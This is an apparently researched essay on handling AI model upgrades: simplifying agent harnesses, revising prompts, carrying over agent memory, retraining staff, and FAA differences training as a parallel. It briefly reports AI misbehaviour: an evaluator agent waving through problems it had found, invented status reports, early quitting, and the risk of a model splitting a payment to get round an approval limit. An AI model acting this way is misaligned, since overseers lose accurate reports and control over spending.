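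His new harness had three agents. A planner expanded the request into a specification. A generator built the application in sprints, one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on written criteria for finished work, 27 of them in one sprint. If the work failed any criterion, the generator had to fix it. Like the Center for AI Safety's critic agent, the evaluator was separate because agents overrate their own work. Even so, in early runs the evaluator found real problems, dismissed them as minor and approved the work, and he needed several rounds of tuning to make it strict enough.

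He asked for a program for making retro video games. Opus 4.5 alone took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200. The cheap version looked fine at first, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The expensive version had some odd physics and a wall the player couldn't get past, but its game was playable.

Rajasekaran then tried to make the harness cheaper. He first cut it back radically and added some new ideas, but its results no longer matched the original's, and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. After that he removed one component at a time and checked the effect. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while he was doing this, which gave him another reason to think some parts were unnecessary.

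He removed the sprints first, and Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours without them. He kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator now checked the work only after a complete build. It wasted money on tasks that Opus 4.6 already did reliably, but it still found faults in work at the edge of the model's ability, so deciding when to use it follows the same logic as the cost rule for human checks.

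To test the simpler harness, he asked for a music production program that runs in a browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

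The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. But the faults the evaluator found led to the second and third builds, which cost another $42.77. Including those builds, the evaluator accounted for about 43% of the bill. It found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. A customer who wanted to record music would probably pay to find those faults, but someone who wanted a quick prototype might not.

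The drop from $200 to $124.70 doesn't show how much the simplification saved, because the application and the model also changed. Rajasekaran doesn't report running the old harness on the music program.

### What one-at-a-time removal can miss

This is a developer's account of a few runs, which he judged largely by using the applications himself. When he removed the sprints, he also moved the evaluator to the end, was using a new model, and was rewriting the prompts for the applications' AI features. His conclusion that Opus 4.6 didn't need sprints is plausible, but he didn't separately measure the effect of removing them.

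Even a stricter version of the method can go wrong when components depend on one another. The handoff document in the old harness existed only because of the context resets. If somebody had removed the document but kept the resets, each new agent would have started without a record of the previous agent's work, and the document would have seemed essential, even though it is unnecessary once the resets are removed.

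Components can also duplicate each other. Suppose an error occurs in 10% of cases, and two checks each catch 80% of those errors independently. With both checks, 0.4% of cases still contain the error. With only one check, 2% do, so removing either check seems to add only 1.6 percentage points. A firm that tested each removal separately and then dropped both checks would be back at 10%. It could avoid this by leaving the first check out while it tested removing the second.

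Testing every combination would settle such questions, but a harness with six removable parts has 64 versions. At the price of the music program, running each version once would cost about $8,000, while running only the full harness and the six versions that each lack one part would cost less than $900. A reasonable compromise is to test parts together when one exists to support another or when both guard against the same error.

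Rare failures are harder to detect. If a step prevents a failure that would otherwise occur in one run out of 50, there is a 94% chance that three runs without the step will all avoid that failure. A firm would need about 150 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%, which would cost nearly $19,000 at $125 a run.

The early wrapping-up that led to the resets is a failure that became rare. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the behaviour as gone in Opus 4.5 and the resets as no longer useful. But according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that later model occasionally cuts its work short or suggests a new session in very long sessions, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. A few short test runs would miss the problem, as would a test without the countdown.

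A firm can protect itself by keeping a removed step ready to switch back on. If the step is a check, the firm can also keep running it on a small sample of live work and log what it would have caught. This takes much less work than checking everything, and over a few months it covers far more cases than a test run before the step was removed.

### Instructions that a newer model takes literally

Prompts also accumulate instructions that compensate for an older model's weaknesses. If a model often fails to use the policy search, for example, someone may add that it MUST use it, in capitals. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models did, so such wording can make them use tools unnecessarily. Anthropic recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told, so old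 instructions to verify can make it check too much, which adds time and cost. Anthropic advises deleting those instructions rather than softening them.

*The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7* (Huryn, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's migration guide that the model "will not silently generalize". Suppose a prompt asks a code reviewer to report only serious problems. An older model might mention a doubtful case anyway, and the team may have come to rely on that. A more literal model leaves it out. The team then sees fewer reported bugs and may conclude that the new model is worse at finding them. To get the doubtful cases back, the team only has to ask for them in the prompt.

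Outdated instructions can send work to a weaker model. Some firms tell a model to write out its reasoning so that staff can follow it. With Fable 5, this instruction can trigger a safeguard against extracting the model's reasoning, and the request may then go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology questions do.

Instructions also start to contradict one another as different people add them. In its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that told the model both to document code as appropriate and to add no comments. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Anthropic replaced a rule that limited comments to one short line with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The result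 is encouraging, but it depends on how well the tests detect harm. Anthropic's first tests of the length limit it added to Claude Code in April missed the harm the limit did.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting again with the smallest prompt that still does what the product promises, then adjusting it against representative examples. OpenAI says that old prompts often spell out the process in detail because earlier models needed the help, and that this detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. The insurer can try this even though Rajasekaran's radical cut failed, because each of his tests took hours and cost over $100, while the insurer can run a short prompt on its 200 closed claims and see which ones go wrong. If it then adds instructions back one at a time, it learns what each one does.

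Some rules should be in the short prompt from the start. OpenAI reserves words like "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions, such as safety rules and required fields. The insurer's ban on promising payment before approval is such a rule. Even a perfect model would need it, because the model has no access to the firm's policy unless somebody states it.

Some releases don't require this work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says prompts written for Fable 5 should perform well on Fable 5.1 without changes, so a firm can run the old prompt first and rewrite it only if the results are worse.

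### Notes that the old model left behind

Agents that work for weeks or months need to store information outside the context window, often as notes they write themselves. After an upgrade, the new model inherits the old model's notes. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested the effects of this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They created 48 artificial work histories and asked 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from training. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote notes on every history, then answered the questions from their own notes and from the other model's.

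| Notes written by | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Qwen lost 13.3 percentage points when it was given Llama's notes, while Llama gained 9.9 from Qwen's. These effects nearly cancel out, so Goyal and Ray's planned test for an average loss of more than five points did not find one. Both models did about equally well with Qwen's notes, which suggests that which model wrote the notes mattered more than which model read them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5%. A firm that upgrades usually gives a better model the notes of a worse one, and performance fell in that direction here.

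The new model can't repair such notes by rewriting them, because rewriting can't recover the missing facts. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if it restored 90% of the accuracy the new model achieved with its own notes. Rewriting never reached that level. When Qwen could go back to the original history, it succeeded for 34 of the 48, at a typical cost of $0.76 each. Llama succeeded for none, because every attempt hit the model's output limit before finishing. A firm should therefore keep the original records where privacy rules allow, and test rebuilding notes from them before relying on it.

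Storing facts in a fixed format, such as project, deadline and date, worked much better. Accuracy was between 84% and 99%, and changed by about 0.1 percentage points or less when the other model filled in the fields. But Goyal and Ray had designed the format around the kinds of facts in their histories. An insurer could store claim dates this way, but might struggle to fit in a note that one broker's photographs are often old.

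Many agents search stored text using an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. When the model is upgraded, the stored passages need to be converted again. When Goyal and Ray switched to a newer embedding model, answers became 11.9 points more accurate with the whole store converted, but only 5.0 points more accurate with half of it converted. The software kept running on the half-converted store without an error message because both models produce lists of 1,024 numbers.

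Goyal and Ray also tried a quick check with 20 questions. It predicted accuracy on the other 140 to within about ten points on average, which is accurate enough to stop a disastrous switch but not to approve a good one. The study used two small models from different companies instead of successive versions of one model, so its percentages may not carry over to a commercial upgrade.

### Less scaffolding or different scaffolding

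Some support becomes unnecessary as models improve. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with a harness that gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots. This example alone doesn't show that a firm should strip down its harness after every release.

Rajasekaran disagrees, expecting better models to make new kinds of harness worthwhile as the old ones become unnecessary. The providers' guides support this view. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 recommends removing old instructions, but also adding a place to store lessons from earlier work and separate agents to verify results. In Anthropic's tests, a new instruction to check every progress claim against tool results nearly eliminated invented status reports. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests new prompts for GPT-6 Astra because the model may stop to ask questions when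 users expect it to carry on, and may delegate less work than they want. Fable 5 delegates more readily than its predecessors, so a firm switching between Fable 5 and Astra might have to reverse its instructions about delegation.

A component can also become more useful as models improve. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room Anthropic gave it for compaction. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Part of that rise must come from the newer models being better at searching. Still, a team that had rejected compaction after testing it with Sonnet 4.5 would have had good reason to try again. The record of a workflow should therefore include steps the firm tried and rejected, so it can retest them too.

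Safeguards need the most care, because a more capable model can weaken them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of access tokens, the credentials that let software use other systems. Narrowing what a token permits limits the damage if an attacker tricks the model into using it, but this assumes that the model can't do much with limited access. Anthropic chose not to rely on that assumption and moved the tokens out of reach of the code that Claude writes. The insurer might have a similar problem if its software lets the model make payments of up to $500 without approval. That limit could contain the mistakes of a model that handles one payment at a time, but a more capable model might get around it by splitting a $2,000 claim into four payments.

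## Preparing people for a changed model

Suppose the handlers at the imaginary insurer have learned to read endorsements closely, and they catch every error there but no others. On the 200 test claims, three of the old model's errors would get past them. The new model makes its errors on deadlines instead, and if nobody warns the handlers, all ten would get past them. The insurer would then send out more than three times as many wrong decisions, even though the new model is more accurate.

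Real handlers would notice some of the deadline errors and miss some of the errors on endorsements, so the true effect would be smaller, though it could easily still be a loss.

### How people learn where a model fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn an AI's error boundary. People were paid online to play a game in which they judged whether objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer for each object. Accepting a correct recommendation earns the player 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one loses her 16. She can also press a button that always gives the right answer but earns her nothing. The right answers are random, so nobody can get better at spotting defects. The only way to make money reliably is to learn which objects Marvin gets wrong.

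In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she learned to override Marvin on those, but she kept accepting its answers for small blue circles until they cost her money too. She then made another mistake on a small red circle before working out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45, and the pattern involved only two features.

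More complicated error patterns were harder to learn. Players earned less when Marvin failed on two separate kinds of object, and generally when the objects had more visible features. Random errors were a bigger problem. Players improved with practice when Marvin was wrong about 85% of one kind of object and never about anything else. When it was also wrong about 15% of everything else, only about half of the players made the best choice, and practice hardly helped. This may be partly because players had little to gain from working out when to trust Marvin. When it was right 85% of the time, accepting its answer earned an average of one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

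Each condition had 25 players. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't really trying, but that may also have removed some who tried and failed. If so, the results make learning look easier than it is.

A firm can teach its staff to check deadlines if the model's errors are concentrated there. If a new model's errors are scattered, staff have no pattern to learn, so the firm has to either check every case or accept the errors and track how many there are with random samples.

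### An update that lowered the score

Bansal and colleagues used the same game to test what happens when the AI changes. Players judged 150 objects, and at the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The new errors depended on the player's group.

In the first group the error boundary stayed the same, so Marvin failed on the same kind of object as before, but less often. The second group got a compatible update, which removed some errors and added none. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin was wrong about some objects it used to get right.

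The compatible update improved the players' results. Players who got the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

For example, before the update, a player who knows the error boundary accepts Marvin's answer on 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the updated Marvin gets all the old problem objects right but fails on a different 15%. The table compares a player who keeps her old habits with one who has learned the new boundary.

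| Marvin | Old habits, cents per object | New boundary learned, cents per object |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Compatible update | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Incompatible update | 0.2 | 3.4 |

After the incompatible update, the player with old habits still accepts Marvin's answers for 80% of objects, but those answers are now right for only 65% of objects and wrong for 15%. She earns an average of 0.2 cents per object (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), which is 3 cents less than before the update. Once she learns when to trust the new model, it could earn her 0.2 cents more per object than the old one did.

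Players' performance stabilised again before the game ended, so relearning took fewer than 75 rounds. A handler who deals with 25 claims a day would handle 75 in three days, but she would probably need much longer to relearn. The players found out after every object whether they were right, while a handler may not hear about a missed deadline until a customer complains weeks later, if she hears at all. Deadline errors also affected only 5% of claims in the insurer's test.

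However, a handler can spot a wrong deadline by checking the policy, whereas a player can't tell from looking at an object whether Marvin has made a mistake. The game is good evidence that a more accurate model can make people's results worse by invalidating what they have learned, but an insurer can't use it to estimate how big the loss would be.

Developers could spare users some of this relearning. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed training the new model with an additional penalty:

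total penalty = usual penalty for errors + weight × penalty for errors on cases the old model got right

Without such a penalty, retraining can introduce many new errors. In one of their tests, a simple model for predicting hospital deaths performed better after training on 5,000 cases instead of 200, but it got 60% of the cases its predecessor had gotten right wrong. A moderate weight on the penalty preserved more of the old correct answers with little loss of performance, while a high weight could reduce performance a lot. A firm that rents a model can't set this weight, so its staff have to adjust to the model's changes.

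### How slowly beliefs change

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how people revise their opinion of an AI. They had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with a standard formula for learning from evidence:

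new belief = (prior strength × old belief + successes) ÷ (prior strength + successes + failures)

Prior strength is the number of cases a person's earlier opinion counts for. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half the amount the formula gives. They also carried their opinions from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three or four points higher, even though the AI's accuracy differed between the two tasks.

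The AI didn't change during this experiment, but the formula shows why it matters whether people know about a change. Suppose a handler has watched the old model get 186 out of 200 claims right, so she believes it is 93% reliable. The new model then gets five of its first ten claims wrong. If she thinks it is the same model, the formula puts its reliability at (186 + 5) ÷ 210, or 91%. If she knows it is new and treats her old experience as worth only ten cases, the formula gives (9.3 + 5) ÷ 20, or about 72%. Her reasoning is sound in the first case, but her estimate barely changes because nearly all her evidence is about a model the firm no longer uses.

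An average of half the recommended change could mean that everyone adjusts their estimate a little or that many people don't adjust at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of estimates didn't change after feedback. Among those that did, the relationship with the formula's recommendation was nearly one to one, at 0.949, compared with 0.494 overall. Leaving out the unchanged estimates is bound to raise the figure, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once something gets their attention. An unchanged answer on a slider may also hide a small change of mind, rounding or boredom.

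Participants were more likely to change their estimate when a result was far from what they expected. Those who never changed it during the 30 trials started out about as wrong as everyone else, but by the end of a task they were off by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 for the others. If this pattern holds at work, telling a handler about one more mistake will often not change her opinion. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing whether summaries of the AI's results over many cases work better.

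### Accepting a worse model

People can also choose the worse of two models when they see both. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a software agent as it moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, a program picked the ready-made version of the agent that best matched the corrections so far. The new version was sometimes worse, and the researchers warned participants that it might be.

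Three groups then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the grid it had just corrected, one on a random grid, and one on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. A fourth group only got a message that the agent had changed, and the new version replaced the old one automatically.

When the new version was worse on average across 18 grids, people who watched it on the grid they had corrected made the right choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the grid chosen for contrast. Solomon and colleagues attribute the difference largely to people's assumption that their feedback must have helped. That is probably part of the explanation, but a new version could do better on the corrected grid and worse elsewhere, so some of these people may have correctly judged what they saw. A manager who tries a new model on her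 favourite prompt could make the same mistake.

Participants were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of demonstration, so asking them which one had helped would not have revealed the difference.

The reasons an AI gives can also affect how people feel about an update without affecting what they do. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) ran one experiment in which 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, and two in which 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The AI gave recommendations and, as its reasons, the two facts that had counted most in each one. Halfway through, the researchers announced that they had updated the AI. Within each experiment, everyone got the same recommendations before and after the announcement, but the AI's reasons changed more for some participants than for others.

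Changing the reasons had no reliable effect on how often people followed the AI. It did affect their opinion of the AI in the loan experiments, where people had their own ideas about what matters. When the reasons changed from facts such as the month of the loan to income and credit score, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations more than when the reasons stayed the same. When the reasons changed from sensible to odd, satisfaction fell by about as much. Stated trust moved in the same directions, though less clearly.

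Among participants who had understood the old model best, those who noticed a bigger change in the model's reasons also tended to think the new model was more accurate. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people expect updates to be improvements. A firm that surveys its staff after an upgrade may therefore learn mostly whether the new model's explanations sound sensible. It would learn more by logging which answers staff accept and whether those answers are right.

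### What an organisation can do

An organisation has several ways to prepare people, and most of them have little direct evidence behind them.

| Method | Example at the insurer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change | "We switch to a new model on Monday" | Recommended in design guidelines; none of these experiments compares it with saying nothing |
| List of differences | "Better on endorsements, worse on deadlines" | Recommended, but not tested in these experiments |
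| Examples of new failures | Three claims with wrong deadlines, next to the old model's correct answers | Solomon and colleagues tested something similar in a simple game |
| Supervised practice | Twenty closed claims, with the right answer after each | Bansal and colleagues' players relearned from feedback, but none practised before the switch |
| Closer checking | Handlers check everything for the first two weeks | Not tested in these experiments |

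A notice is easy to give and gives people a reason to rely less on their old experience, but they still don't know what to look for. The ten portrait researchers in the diary study by Mohanty and colleagues knew that they had a new model and still came up with conflicting theories about it. Solomon and colleagues' experiment can't show how well a notice works, because the group that got one had no way to reject the new version. That group's agents scored lower on average (8.11) than those of the group that saw the contrasting grids (9.77), but this may only show that being able to reject an update is better than having to accept every one.

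A list of differences can tell people what to look for. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), in which some of the researchers summarize the update experiment, recommends helping users understand how a model has changed when full compatibility would reduce accuracy too much. Wang and Yin suggest pointing out which parts of an explanation have changed and why. The list should be short, since players in the assembly-line game had trouble with even two kinds of error. The firm should also base it on its own tests, because a provider's release notes are unlikely to cover how the model handles deadlines in home insurance.

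The insurer can use its eight negative flips, the claims that only the old model got right, as examples. They correspond to Solomon and colleagues' contrasting grids, and the insurer can find them only because it knows the right answers to its test claims. Showing handlers only failures could make them distrust a model that is better overall, so the insurer should also tell them that the new model got 12 claims right that the old one got wrong.

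Practice is the best way to find out whether any of this has worked. A supervisor could give each handler 20 closed claims, five of them with deadline errors, and go through the right answer after each one. A handler who usually catches only half of such errors has about a 3% chance of finding all five. One who catches 70% has a 17% chance, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a handler is very good at finding them. Handlers will probably also catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in practice, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

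A period of closer checking helps people find errors that the tests missed. If a new kind of error affects 4% of claims, a handler who checks 75 claims thoroughly has a 95% chance of finding at least one. For an error that affects 1% of claims, she needs to check about 300, which takes 12 working days at 25 claims a day. Ten handlers who tell each other what they find would cover the same number in little more than a day. This only works if they check against the policy itself, because otherwise they may not recognise the error.

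Handlers should start checking deadlines on the day of the switch but keep reading endorsements for a while, since the test set may contain too few endorsements to rule out errors there. An unnecessary check takes a few minutes, while a wrong refusal can leave a customer unable to repair their house.

Doing all of this for every release would take a lot of working time. If the firm finds no new kind of error in its tests, a notice and a few days of closer checking are probably enough. Practice is worth the time when people have to look for something different. Differences training for pilots who move to a variant of an aircraft they already fly is based on roughly the same idea.

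## How aviation decides what training a changed aircraft needs

An airline pilot who moves from one version of the Boeing 737 to another has to learn what is different, as a claims handler does when the AI model changes. For pilots, though, a public authority decides how much training the move requires, usually after watching people fly both aircraft. In the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets out the procedure in *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), advisory circular 120-53C. The FAA issued the original circular in 1991 and replaced the previous version, 120-53B, in September 2025. The circular is guidance, but the regulations behind it are binding.

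A pilot needs a type rating to command a large or jet-powered aircraft. The rating is a permanent entry on the pilot's certificate for that type. When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, the FAA has to decide whether pilots need a new type rating or only differences training for the new variant. For each project, the agency sets up a Flight Standardization Board, a group of its own staff, to compare the new or modified aircraft (the candidate aircraft) with a reference aircraft (the base aircraft), usually one that pilots already fly.

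### From a list of differences to a test plan

The manufacturer first lists the differences in two tables, one for design and one for manoeuvres. Each row describes a difference and shows whether it changes how the aircraft flies and whether it changes a procedure. The manufacturer then proposes a level of training and a level of checking for that row, from A, the lightest, to E. In the FAA's sample tables, a tailskid that pilots have to look at before departure gets an A for training and checking. A speedbrake with variable positions, which changes how the aircraft flies and a procedure, gets a D for both.

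The result depends heavily on which aircraft is used as the base for comparison. Suppose a manufacturer makes four small changes to a design, one after another. Comparing each version with the one before would show only a small difference each time, but a pilot moving from the original to the latest version would face all four changes at once. The FAA therefore wants a base aircraft that shows both the largest differences and the sum of the changes over the life of the design.

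Before anyone flies, the manufacturer and the board agree on the tests, the pilots' qualifications and how to interpret the possible results. This makes it harder for either side to change the passing standard later. Some changes need no flight test. If a new version can carry more passengers or is a freighter, the board can decide by analysis, provided that the aircraft handles the same and pilots can learn the differences from reading or a lesson.

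### The six tests

| Test | Question | Who takes it | If they pass | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Are the two aircraft equivalent, apart from things pilots can learn by reading or in a lesson? | Pilots current on the base aircraft, with no training on the candidate | Level A or B | Usually T2 and T3 |
| T2 | Does the candidate handle like the base aircraft? | Pilots current on the base aircraft, with no training on the candidate | T3 | Level E, a separate type rating and T5 |
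| T3 | Does the proposed differences training work? | Pilots who have just had that training | Level B, C or D | Better training and a retest, or Level E |
| T4 | Would looser rules for staying current be as safe? | Depends on the proposal | The looser rules apply | The old rules stay |
| T5 | Does the full course for a separate type work? | Pilots who have just taken that course | The FAA recommends the course | A revised course and a retest |
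| T6 | Can takeoffs and landings in one aircraft count towards the requirement for the other? | Pilots refreshed on the base aircraft, with no training on the candidate | Full or partial credit | No credit |

In T2, pilots fly a set of normal and emergency manoeuvres in the base aircraft and then repeat them in the candidate. The board judges whether the pilots meet the usual standard and how much harder they find the candidate. Because the pilots have had no training on the candidate, the test measures whether their habits from the base aircraft still work. A safety pilot from the manufacturer sits beside them and may run checklists and make routine calls, but may not help with the handling.

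T3 tests the proposed training. After completing it, the pilots take a check and then fly realistic trips with ordinary weather, routes and air traffic control. The FAA includes the trips because a check samples only a little of what pilots know, in a very structured setting. On the trips, the board can look for mistakes that the differences between the two aircraft might cause, including when pilots alternate between them. If the pilots fail because the training was poor, the manufacturer can improve it and try again with different pilots, but not at a lower level. For example, if the training fails at Level D, the next attempt can be at D or E.

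The board doesn't run every test for every change. A draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the Boeing 737, which follows a revision of August 2026, lists the evaluations of that family since 2016. The board ran T2 and T3 to compare the 737-8, the first 737 MAX, with the older 737-800. It used only T1 to compare the longer 737-9 with the 737-8, and it approved a touchscreen by analysis in 2025. In March 2019, it ran T1 on two versions of the flight control software for the same aircraft.

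### Difference levels A to E

The Boeing 757 and 767 examples in the next table come from the FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007).

| Level | Training | Check after training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The pilot reads a bulletin or a manual revision | None at the time | A radio panel in a different place |
| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | An oral or written exam, or a computer self-test | The hydraulic systems of the 757-200 and 767-200 |
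| C | Practice on a device that reproduces a particular system | A check of that system or task on such a device | A different flight management system, the computer that handles navigation |
| D | Practice of whole manoeuvres in real time, on a more realistic device | A check of all relevant differences on such a device | The displays and switch positions of the 767-200 and 767-400 |
| E | Practice in a highly realistic full simulator or the aircraft | Normally a full proficiency check in such a simulator or the aircraft | A major difference in handling |

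A pilot at Level C practises one system or task by itself, whereas a pilot at Level D has to combine several skills at the pace of a real flight. The FAA sets training and checking separately, so an entry of C/B means practice on a device followed by an exam. (The FAA also grades full simulators from A to D, and Level E training needs one graded C or D.)

Variants can normally share a type rating only up to Level D because, under US regulations, a type includes modifications that don't change the handling or flight characteristics. If pilots can fly the candidate to the usual standard without training, as T2 requires, their basic flying skill carries over and they need to learn only the differences. If they can't, they need to practise in a realistic simulator or the aircraft itself, and the FAA treats the candidate as another type. T3 can also lead to Level E, for example when pilots turn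 out to need nearly as much training as for a new aircraft.

Two aircraft on the same type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, get the same type rating if the training differences don't exceed Level D. Aircraft from the same manufacturer with different certificates get separate ratings, but the FAA can treat these ratings as common, as it does for the 757 and 767. The main exception to the Level D limit is for equipment such as head-up displays, which project flight information in front of the pilot's eyes. Pilots may need Level E training to use one, but the aircraft keeps its type rating.

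ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, criticised the levels in *Flight Standardization Board Training Differences & Device Levels Requirements* (2021). The FAA defined Levels A and B by how pilots are taught and Levels C and D by the device they use, so the boundaries were not always clear. The committee preferred to define each level by what a pilot must master, from simple knowledge at A to complex skills at E, and then choose a device that can teach it. It also wanted to stop using Level E for head-up displays because it considered this use inconsistent with the rule on type ratings.

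ACT ARC also objected to two conditions for Level A, that a difference requires little or no change in procedure and that forgetting it does no harm. It argued that neither condition has anything to do with how hard the difference is to learn. A new operating limit may be vital for safety, yet a pilot can learn it by reading one line. The FAA kept both conditions in 2025. The condition about harm is defensible because nobody checks a pilot straight after Level A training, so a dangerous gap in knowledge could go unnoticed. But the FAA's system also allows Level A training to be combined with a Level B check, which could solve that problem.

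### Reading one cell of the Boeing 737 table

After the tests, the board sends a draft of its conclusions to the manufacturer, airlines, pilots' associations and others for comment, then publishes a report. The report summarises the requirements in a Master Differences Requirements table, which has two cells for each pair of aircraft, one for each direction in which a pilot might switch. Each cell lists the highest training level and the highest checking level from the detailed tables.

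The cell for a pilot moving from the 737NG, the generation before the MAX, to the 737 MAX contains E*/B, and the cell for the reverse move contains B/B. A few rows from the FAA's detailed tables for the 737-800 and 737-8 show where these entries come from. MCAS is the flight-control function involved in two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX.

| Difference | To the MAX | Back to the NG |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the nose landing gear | A/A | A/A |
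| Number of positions of the landing gear lever | B/B | B/B |
| Engine transfer switch, only on the MAX | B/B | A/A |
| MCAS, only on the MAX | B/B | A/A |
| Demonstration of MCAS in flight | E*/A | No entry |
| False angle-of-attack reading during takeoff | E*/A | No entry |
| Highest levels in the full tables | E*/B | B/B |

The E comes from just three manoeuvres: the two in the table and a demonstration of the monitor that compares the two flight control computers' trim commands. Nearly every other difference on the MAX needs only a lesson or some reading. The asterisk refers to a list of special training that every pilot must complete before flying the MAX.

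On the ground, pilots study the changed systems and seven emergency checklists, plus one more if their aircraft has a newer angle-of-attack system. They can do most of this with Boeing's computer course. They then practise five things in a MAX simulator graded C or D, or in the aircraft. Each pilot has to fly three of them:

- a stall, or the approach to one, in which MCAS moves the stabilizer (the horizontal surface of the tail)
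- a runaway stabilizer, which moves when it shouldn't and which the pilot has to control by hand
- an approach, a go-around and levelling off with manual control of the stabilizer

Either pilot can fly the other two exercises, the trim monitor demonstration and the takeoff with a false angle-of-attack reading. Pilots may do the runaway stabilizer and manual control exercises in an NG simulator. According to the table, the check can be as light as a written exam or a computer self-test.

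A pilot moving back to the NG needs only a lesson and a check of that kind. Several requirements are lighter because the NG lacks a system that the MAX has, so the pilot has nothing new to operate. But the loss of a system can also require training. The MAX has a function that helps with landing when the elevator, which controls the aircraft's pitch, is jammed, and pilots need Level B training on this difference whether they are moving to the MAX or back to the NG. The board tested the training for each direction separately, from the 737-800 to the 737-8 in 2016 and back in 2017.

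The tables are inconsistent about five flight-control features, including this landing aid. For each, the FAA states that the way the aircraft flies doesn't change when a pilot moves to the MAX but does change when the pilot moves back, even though a difference between two aircraft must apply in both directions. The training level is B both ways, so the inconsistency makes no practical difference here.

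All versions of the 737 share a single type rating despite the Level E training, probably because that training didn't result from a failed handling test. In 2019 the board compared the 737-8 with the 737-800 again, using revised software, and confirmed its earlier finding on handling. The FAA treats the exercises as special training within the existing type, much as it treats training for head-up displays.

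For pilots of the two generations before the NG, the cells for moving straight to the MAX read only "Not Evaluated". The board doesn't work out a level by adding up the steps in between.

### Flying more than one variant

Many airlines assign the same pilots to several variants. In mixed-fleet flying, pilots operate a base aircraft and one or more related aircraft. The airline gets credit for what the aircraft have in common, which means that training, a check or recent experience on one counts towards a requirement for another. The aircraft must come from the same manufacturer, and the FAA must have found them similar enough.

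Each airline adapts the published minimums to its own fleet in a set of tables, which an FAA inspector must approve. The airline may train pilots at a higher level than the minimum. A pilot who flies three variants must meet the requirements in every relevant cell of the tables.

The FAA's 2007 proposal gives the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 as an example of credit. They differ in size but handle alike, so the agency allowed recent takeoffs and landings in one to count towards the requirement for another. The proposal also introduced a test called T6 to make it clearer to manufacturers how to qualify for this kind of credit. Pilots make at least three takeoffs and landings in the candidate aircraft without the autopilot, and the manufacturer has to consider the effects of weight, balance and crosswind when designing the test.

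The FAA argued that credit avoids the cost of teaching pilots the same things twice, and that airlines had flown the 757 and 767 safely with a common type rating. A long safe record is good evidence that the common rating doesn't often cause accidents, but weaker evidence about how often pilots confuse the two aircraft and correct themselves in time.

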